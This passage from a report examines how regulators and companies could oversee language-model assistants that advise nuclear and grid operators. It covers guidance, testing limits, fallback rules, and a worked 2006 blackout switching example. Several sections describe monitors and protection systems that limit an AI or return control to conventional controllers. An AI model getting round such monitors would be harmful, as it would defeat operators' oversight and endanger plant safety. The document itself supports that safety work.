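However, the agencies don't rule out advice. They describe AI that gives operators recommendations to support their decisions, and write that language models can help companies make better decisions. The sentence about safety therefore doesn't exclude levels 1 to 4, as long as the operator actually decides. If a crew approved every recommendation within two seconds, the assistant would in effect be making the decisions.

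The guidance also places most language models in the company's business network, possibly working on data exported from the plant, and predictive models closer to the equipment. It recommends designs in which the plant's network sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An attacker who took over the assistant could then mislead people but would have no direct route to the pumps. A level 5 assistant fits this design badly because it would need some route back in.

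CISA advises companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the AI only gives advice, a company can put its recommendations through the existing process for approving changes. This would work for advice to replace a bearing next month, but a crew dealing with a falling water level can't wait for a change review.

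The demands for a fallback are more concrete:

- The company should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- It should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before it makes that switch.
- Its safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.
- Operators should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other sensors, or their own senses.
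- Suppliers should tell the company if they learn that the AI can give improper advice, and the company should be able to turn AI features off.

Companies should also compare the number of false warnings with the number of real problems. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 machines a day, and one has a fault. If it finds the fault but also flags 2% of the 999 healthy machines, operators get about 20 false warnings along with the real one. Only about 5% of the warnings are real, even though the assistant is right about 98% of the machines.

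The agencies don't say how many false alarms are acceptable. In their fictional example of AI that predicts generator failures, downtime must fall by 25% and the data may use no more than 80% of the network's capacity, but false alarms need only be "rare". The guidance is voluntary.

### Principles from three nuclear regulators

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others may still refuse it.

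The paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Where failure would be minor, companies may have more freedom, especially if people make the decisions. Where failure could be serious but people can check the output before using it, the paper calls for a robust checking process. In the hardest cases, failure could be serious and nobody can check the output in a reasonable time, so the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage.

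The same assistant can fall into different groups depending on how much time people have to check its output. An engineer might have a week to check a diagnosis of a worn pump, while a crew in an emergency might have three minutes to check a diagnosis. The crew's assistant is still at level 3, but in practice it belongs with the hardest cases. The FDA reasons similarly about urgent medical advice.

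A use that looks harmless can also affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and places unnecessary demands on its safety systems. A level 4 assistant in the maintenance office could therefore add risk without advising the control room.

Another example is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. The regulators know of no standards specific to it. They would expect the utility to start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify where these don't fit AI, and add protection to cover the gaps. Conventional software could provide this protection, since existing standards fully apply to it. The software layer around the Greek grid assistant is protection of this kind.

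The paper states that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Human reliability analysts need that failure probability. A utility can measure an AI's error rate on test questions, but that rate may not hold in a future emergency.

### Britain and the international bodies

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says research it commissioned in 2021 found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound" but suggested improvements. ONR (2026) also commissioned a route map, published in March 2026, that outlines a framework for assessing AI systems and a programme of further work. A companion report proposes monitors that limit what an AI system can do.

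ONR also uses regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work out how to show that a new system is safe before it is used more widely. In May 2026, it published the findings of a seven-month sandbox project on computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). Neither task involves advising an operator in words, so a company would still have to work out much of how to show that a language model assistant is safe.

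The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency don't license plants. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* belongs to a series that presents good practices and practical examples. ONR is chairing work on another IAEA document about the safety and security of AI. The Nuclear Energy Agency supports three international sandboxes on AI in nuclear energy, according to an ONR funding proposal. None of this work sets a binding limit for any of the five levels.

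### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for keeping the existing rules is that most of them specify results. A regulation requiring a crew to restore cooling within ten minutes, for example, would apply whether the crew used a paper procedure or an assistant. Bye's view that every technology should meet the same demands supports this approach. New rules could also go out of date quickly, while a guide is easier to revise.

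*Status report on regulatory criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that one rule for all AI would be difficult to write because the applicable regulations depend on the use. For example, an AI system that schedules maintenance raises different questions from one that helps set a plant's technical specifications. But the report concludes that someone needs to establish which regulations apply before plants use AI in design or operations.

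Critics think the NRC is moving too slowly. The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* complains that the United States, unlike other nuclear powers, hasn't updated its rules for AI in nuclear plants. The contrast seems overstated, since Britain also relies mainly on its existing approach. "Unregulated" is also too strong, because the rules on licensed operators and plant changes still apply. The critics' arguments about explainability and responsibility are stronger.

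The three regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and notice when it misbehaves. They can't do this with a language model. An opinion article on Energy Central argues that nobody can definitively audit such a model or permanently fix a fault in it, so it should never control the grid. This argument is strong against level 5 but weak against level 1, where the operator can check the document itself. At levels 3 and 4, its strength depends on whether the operator can check the advice independently.

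Responsibility is also unsettled. CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety, but the three nuclear regulators write that a person "may or may not be responsible" for a machine's behaviour. Suppose an assistant wrongly recommends shutting off a feed pump, and the operator agrees after 20 seconds. The operator and the utility hold the licences, so the NRC would hold them to account, not the software supplier. But that doesn't settle how much checking the NRC could fairly expect of the operator in 20 seconds.

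The International Society of Automation (2025), which also published the alarm standard, wants "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems. Clear limits would be easier for companies to follow and for inspectors to check than general principles. The limits would need to depend on what the AI does, because limits based only on the technology would apply equally to an AI that searches manuals and one that controls a pump.

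Regulators also need rules for their own use of AI. Stein notes that existing human factors guidance from the NRC and the IAEA covers applicants' systems, not the regulator's own reviews. An NRC reviewer might one day use a language model to assess an application for a language model assistant, and both models could overlook the same fault.

The existing rules seem adequate for levels 1 and 2, as long as staff can check the original documents and data. Levels 3 and 4 most need new guidance, especially on how much evidence a company must provide before operators use an assistant in an emergency. The table applies each set of rules or advice to the five levels. Most entries are interpretations, since none of these documents uses the five-level scale.

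| Source | Force | Levels 1 and 2: finding and summarising | Levels 3 and 4: diagnosing and recommending | Level 5: carrying out approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor regulations | Binding | No specific limit | A licensed operator must still work the controls | Unclear whether approval counts as working the controls |
| NERC standards | Binding | Protection of grid data may apply | A certified operator stays at the desk; strict security rules may apply | Strict security rules very likely apply |
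| EU AI Act | Binding; postponement of high-risk duties proposed | Mostly outside the high-risk class, except perhaps alarm filters | High-risk if the assistant is a safety component | High-risk if it acts to protect people or equipment |
| CISA and partner agencies | Voluntary guidance | Acceptable, preferably with exported data | Advice is acceptable with human oversight and a fallback | Language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions |
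| CNSC, ONR and NRC | Principles only | More freedom where failure would be minor | Robust checking where failure could be serious | Hard to justify if failure could be serious and nobody has time to check |
| ONR's research and sandboxes | Research and trials; existing British law is binding | No AI-specific limit | No AI-specific limit | Research proposes monitors that limit the AI |
| IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency | Good practices and joint projects | No binding limit | No binding limit | No binding limit |

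## How should plausible but unvalidated advice be handled?

Regulators have not settled how much evidence an assistant needs before it may diagnose faults or recommend actions. Until they do, each company has to decide what its operators may do with plausible advice that nobody has validated. The safest policy is to act on such advice only after a conventional program, an instrument or an approved procedure has confirmed it. Confirmation takes time, so in some emergencies the crew will do better to ignore the assistant.

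### Why tests can't cover free text

Engineers can test an ordinary controller over its whole range because it has a few inputs with known limits. They can't do this with a language model assistant, because an operator can type anything into it and the state of the plant varies too. For example, 20 pieces of equipment that can each be working or broken have more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰), and an operator could ask any question in each one.

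The wording of instructions can change a language model's advice. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes four language model agents that generally analysed a grid well. In one task, however, they treated higher costs as more important than cases with no workable way to run the grid, because their instructions mentioned cost first. A power engineer would do the opposite, since a case with no solution often points to a possible blackout.

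More detailed instructions don't always make a language model's answers more accurate. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports a test in which language models forecast wind turbine output. Adding detail to the instructions cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error from 366 to 167 kW on three-hour forecasts, but raised it from 531 to 661 kW on 48-hour forecasts. A company that tested only the shorter forecasts would have chosen the wrong instructions for the longer ones.

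The number of tests needed is also a problem. For nuclear process control, Bye gives a failure rate on the order of one in a million. To show a rate below that, a company would need about three million runs without a failure. Computers could produce the answers in parallel, but if experts took five minutes to judge each one, they would need 250,000 hours in total. Winther and Fredriksen note in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025) that researchers showed more than three decades ago that testing alone can't provide the assurance that safety-critical software needs.

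The results can also go out of date when a new model version, a revised manual or an edited instruction changes answers that were correct before. Further training doesn't solve this because, according to *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects".

### GAINE, a framework for choosing tests

In July 2026, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory published a framework that helps developers decide which kinds of test they need. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, adapted it from an older one for evaluating control rooms. It covers four phases of a system's life and three types of evaluation:

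| Phase | Verification | Validation | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the data correct? | Do they resemble what users will ask about? | Are they as good and complete as other data? |
| Development | Did the developers build and train the model correctly? | Can the model do the task? | Is it better than earlier versions and rival models? |
| Deployment | Does the whole system stay within its limits? | Can users do their real work with it? | Is it better than the last release? |
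| Monitoring | Does it still meet its requirements? | Does it still work for its users? | Has its performance drifted? |

Each question has one evaluation method for software and another for people, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation. After an update, for instance, a program could rerun a set of stored test questions, while experts review whether the assistant still meets its requirements. Boring and colleagues suggest that a minor update to a well-tested model may need only a few of the 24.

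Boring and colleagues include people in the evaluation because software can miss what they call invisible failures, in which a model that lacks the relevant knowledge gives a plausible but wrong answer. The laboratory had compared versions of MIRACLE, a small language model that searches the NRC's public documents. They found that software scores and human judgements can disagree, though they give no figures for this, and conclude that a good software score doesn't guarantee that a system suits its users.

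An earlier project at the laboratory shows what one of these tests could look like. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave language models questions with the correct background information, with the wrong information, and with none. A company could do the same with its own procedures to test whether the assistant detects that it has the wrong manual.

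GAINE has no pass marks, and Boring and colleagues leave the methods and measures to future guidance. A company could therefore complete all 24 evaluations, find that its assistant is right 95% of the time, and still not know whether that is good enough. The answer depends on how often operators are wrong without help and how often they follow wrong advice. Benchmarking can't settle the question either, because the better of two assistants may still be too unreliable for a control room.

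### Can the safety claim rest on conventional systems?

A company may not need to prove the assistant is reliable if something else keeps the plant safe. Bye argues that where conventional systems work in parallel with an AI, "the safety claim may rest upon the traditional systems, not the AI". A safety claim is a statement the company must support with evidence, such as "the reactor will shut down if the pressure gets too high".

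Winther and Fredriksen illustrate the argument with a car. Its cruise control can use AI because a separate system, which can work with radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. For an industrial plant, they propose letting an AI control the process while a monitor watches the plant and returns control to the old controller if necessary. An independent protection system can still shut everything down. The company then has to show only that neither the AI nor the monitor can affect the protection system.

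They acknowledge that a badly behaved AI would trigger the protection more often, but treat this as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. That is mostly fair, although every extra shutdown is another chance for the protection to fail. If shutdowns rose from one a year to five, failed shutdowns would also become five times as frequent.

The argument is much weaker if operators can override the protection system when the AI advises it. Winther and Fredriksen explicitly exclude interaction between people and AI. An assistant that isn't connected to the protection system can still affect it through the operator. It could encourage a mistaken belief like the one that led the Three Mile Island crew to cut back the emergency water, and so defeat a protection system that was working correctly.

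Suppose a protection system fails once in every 100,000 times the plant needs it. Suppose also that the assistant wrongly advises the crew to block it on one in 1,000 of those occasions, and the crew complies half the time. Wrong advice would then defeat the protection once in 2,000 times, 50 times as often as the system's own faults. The safety claim would therefore depend on the AI. To reduce the rate of failures from wrong advice to that of the system's own faults, the company would have to limit such advice to once in 50,000 times, and it would need about 150,000 test runs without a failure to show that it had.

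The claim can still rest on conventional systems if operators can't block the protection while the danger lasts, or may block it only when instruments that the assistant doesn't interpret show that an approved procedure's conditions are met. A company could also forbid the assistant to advise on blocking or resetting protection. The drawback is that operators would get no such advice when a protection system malfunctions and they need to intervene, but unvalidated advice is a poor reason to intervene. The claim can't rest on a conventional system where safety depends on an action that only an operator can take, such as starting a backup pump by hand.

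The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that an international exercise on AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data also stressed the need to maintain several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that systems built mainly around a language model can't be dependable without a check from outside the model. Conventional software can sometimes provide that check.

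In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) used software to check a language model's proposals for a simulated grid with 186 lines. Some lines were already out of service to reduce wildfire risk, and the model proposed up to three more to switch off, which can redirect power away from overloaded lines. The software checked that each proposal was in the right format, used only available lines and stayed within the limit of three. It then calculated the power flows, first with a simplified method and optionally with a full one that includes voltages.

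The full calculation found no solution for the untrained model's proposal in half of the scenarios. Training the model on examples reduced this failure rate to below 10%. If no proposal passes the checks, the system can default to taking no action, which is sensible for the software but still leaves the operator to deal with an overheating line.

### Rules for a company and a shift

A company can turn these arguments into rules for its operators. Safety researchers at the University of York add that anyone using generative AI needs a way to find its errors and learn how common each type is, so they can decide whether it is safe to keep using it. A rule is marked "proposed" in the table if no published test appears to have measured whether it makes operators' decisions safer.

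| Rule | Reason | Cost | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in writing that the assistant only advises, and on which tasks | Its use may otherwise spread to tasks that nobody has assessed | Operators can't use it for some questions it might answer well | Khuhro on the operator's final authority; proposed |
| Require a source for every claim | The operator can open the page or rerun the calculation | More to read, and a citation can make a wrong answer convincing | *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*; software has enforced it for numbers in simulations, but its effect on operators is untested |
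| Check independently before acting | The advice may be wrong in a way that the text doesn't reveal | Time, and software that somebody has to maintain | Chehade and Zhu; tested on a simulated grid, without operators |
| Drop the assistant after a set time | The crew needs enough time for a remedy it knows | The crew may abandon good advice just before confirming it | An inference from official advice to plan a fallback; proposed |
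| Log the question, advice, check and decision | Reviewers can find repeated errors | Review time, and operators may fear blame | University of York; proposed |
| Retest after every update | Answers that were right may now be wrong | Expert time and slower updates | Boring and colleagues; proposed |
| Test for missed events | An assistant that misses a problem looks the same as one with nothing to report | A second method has to run alongside it | Khuhro; tried on simulated grids |

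The written statement should be specific. A crew told that the assistant is "for information only" can't tell whether it may ask about a falling water level. A better statement would allow questions about past events at any time, allow suggestions for switching only when the crew has time to check them, and forbid advice on blocking protection. Bye wants designers to define the operator's role from the first day, since companies have often left it until the end.

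If every claim needs a source, the assistant must sometimes decline to answer. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* proposes measuring how often, after a failed check, a system withholds its numbers and explains why. If 40 checks failed and the system withheld its numbers 38 times, this safe-failure rate would be 95%. The company should investigate the other two cases first, because the operator saw numbers that had failed a check.

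The time limit should depend on the remedy that the crew would otherwise use:

time for the assistant = time until the limit − time the known remedy needs − safety margin

If the answer is zero or less, the crew shouldn't consult the assistant. The company also needs to know how long it usually takes to get a checked answer, including failed attempts. An assistant that writes its advice in ten seconds is of little use if confirming that advice takes eight minutes.

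A small set of stored questions isn't enough for retests. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 6%. With 50 questions, the company would expect one error before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500, it would expect 10 and 30, which is unlikely to be chance. The company should also ask each question several times and in different words. If an assistant has an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has only a 77% chance of getting it right five times in a row (0.95⁵).

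Khuhro advises against letting a model update itself from live grid data, because a company then can't validate it or reproduce its answers. Operators' error reports should instead guide the next tested version.

Testing for missed events requires a list of real problems from another source. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, the agents struggled to decide which lines were most critical and missed one whose failure left the grid with no workable solution. A broader search with ordinary software would have found it. The agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest rounds of analysis but missed a critical failure, so a quick answer may mean an incomplete search.

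*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) offers a more systematic test, in which agents have a fixed number of checks to find dangerous pairs of failures on a simulated grid. It shows whether an agent stops too early and whether it has evidence for its claims. A grid company could do something similar every night by comparing the assistant's list of critical failures with a full conventional analysis. If the analysis found 60 critical failures in a month and the assistant had listed 57 of them, the assistant would have missed 5%.

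### An unfamiliar switching action for an overloaded line

Operators have faced this decision without AI, and a wrong guess once split the European grid into three parts. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a major line to let a cruise ship pass beneath it. This sent more power through other lines, including one to the neighbouring company RWE. The *Final Report* by UCTE, the association that then coordinated Europe's grid companies, describes what followed.

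At 22:08, RWE asked E.ON to act urgently because the current on the shared line had passed its warning level. E.ON's operators connected two busbars, the metal bars that join lines inside a substation, expecting this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes (A). They were in a hurry and neither calculated the effect nor consulted RWE. Later simulations showed that the current rose by 67 A instead. The line disconnected two seconds after the switching, other lines followed, and the grid split about 15 seconds later. Western Europe had to cut off about 17,000 MW of demand.

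The protection system at RWE's end worked as designed and disconnected an overloaded line. It could have supported a claim that the line was safe, but not that customers would keep their electricity. Winther and Fredriksen's distinction between safety and reliability is therefore less reassuring for a grid than for a reactor, which can simply shut down.

A language model could make the same suggestion in more confident prose. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a model proposed moving two line connections to other busbars to relieve an overloaded part of a simulated grid. A simulator then tested the proposal, a step E.ON's operators left out.

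Now take an invented case with similar numbers. A line to a neighbouring company carries 2,050 A, and the current is rising by 5 A a minute. An assistant proposes connecting two busbars and predicts a drop of 80 A. The operator has never done this. The crew could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the real limit.** The operator looks up the protection settings at both ends of the line. As in 2006, the line will disconnect at 3,000 A at the operator's end but at 2,100 A at the neighbour's. The crew therefore has 50 A to spare, not 950 A, and about ten minutes.
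2. **Set the time limit.** The usual remedy is redispatch, which means changing the output of power plants. Suppose that it takes six minutes here. With a margin of one minute, the crew has three minutes to confirm the assistant's idea. A colleague prepares the redispatch meanwhile.
3. **Make the advice exact.** The operator identifies the switch in the grid analysis program and confirms that it is available. The operator also finds out why the busbars are apart. In 2006, E.ON normally kept them apart because connecting them while a certain power plant was running could have produced a short-circuit current too large for the equipment.
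4. **Calculate the effect.** The program uses current measurements to work out the flows and voltages with the busbars connected. It then repeats the calculation with each important line or power plant out of service.
5. **Call the neighbour.** The other company checks the effect on its own lines.
6. **Decide by the third minute.** If any check has failed or is unfinished, the crew drops the idea and starts the redispatch.

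Suppose the program predicts a rise of 67 A. The current would reach 2,117 A and the line would disconnect, so the operators reject the advice. They have lost three minutes but still have time for the redispatch.

If the program instead confirms the drop of 80 A and every other check passes, an authorised operator can approve the switching. The current would fall to 1,970 A. If it then rose at the same rate as before, the crew would have another 26 minutes before the line disconnected. The redispatch should still go ahead, because the line would remain heavily loaded.

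The voltage check matters because switching can solve one problem and create another. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists gaps in voltage control among the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The crew also can't rely on reversing a bad switching action, since nobody could have reversed the one in 2006 within two seconds.

Afterwards, the company should log the case and have engineers study the proposal without time pressure. If it works under a wide range of conditions, they can turn it into an approved procedure, and the next crew won't have to evaluate an unfamiliar idea in three minutes.

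An assistant might have been more useful in 2006 as a search tool. According to UCTE, E.ON's operators didn't know the protection setting at RWE's end, although RWE stated that it had supplied the setting years earlier and mentioned it by phone that evening. The *Interim Report* (2006) calls this information critical. A document search could have found it in the half hour before RWE's urgent call, while there was still time for redispatch.

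### Does checking take too long?

Checking advice can take as long as making the decision without it. Whether it does depends on how often the advice passes. Suppose that reading the advice takes one minute, checking it takes two, and an operator working alone would need five. If the advice fails the check, the operator has to start again. When a share *q* of the advice passes, the average time in minutes is:

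1 + 2 + (1 − *q*) × 5

The average time is less than five minutes only if *q* is above 60%. If half the advice failed, as with the untrained model in Chehade and Zhu's test, the average would be 5.5 minutes and the assistant would slow the operator down. If 8% failed, the average would be 3.4 minutes. These times don't account for the quality of the advice, which may pass a power-flow calculation and still be worse than what the operator would have chosen.

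Switching is a favourable case for an assistant because checking one proposal is much easier than searching for the best one. There are more than a million ways to switch off up to three of 186 lines, but a single power-flow calculation can test any one of them. But conventional programs can search too. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a study of a large US grid in which such programs found better switching actions than operators' prior knowledge and advance studies did. In Chehade and Zhu's test, a small neural network that wasn't a language model had the lowest failure rate in the full calculation, though it occasionally made very costly choices. A company should therefore compare an assistant with conventional software as well as with an unaided operator.

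The objection is strongest for diagnosis, because no program may be able to quickly confirm a cause inferred from dozens of alarms. If that happens in an emergency, the crew should continue with its symptom-based procedure and leave the assistant's theory to engineers outside the control room. The objection is weak for document search, because opening the right page takes seconds.

Designers can save the operator time by running the checks before the advice appears, as planned for eGridGPT. But if the grid model contains a wrong protection setting, like the one E.ON's operators had, a dangerous proposal could pass the checks.

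Time pressure also tempts people to skip checks. E.ON's rules already required operators to confirm, before switching off the first line, that the grid could withstand another failure, but the operators relied on experience instead of a calculation. Software could enforce such a rule by blocking any command based on the assistant's advice until the operator attaches a check result. A senior operator would still need a way to bypass the block in case the checking program failed during an emergency.
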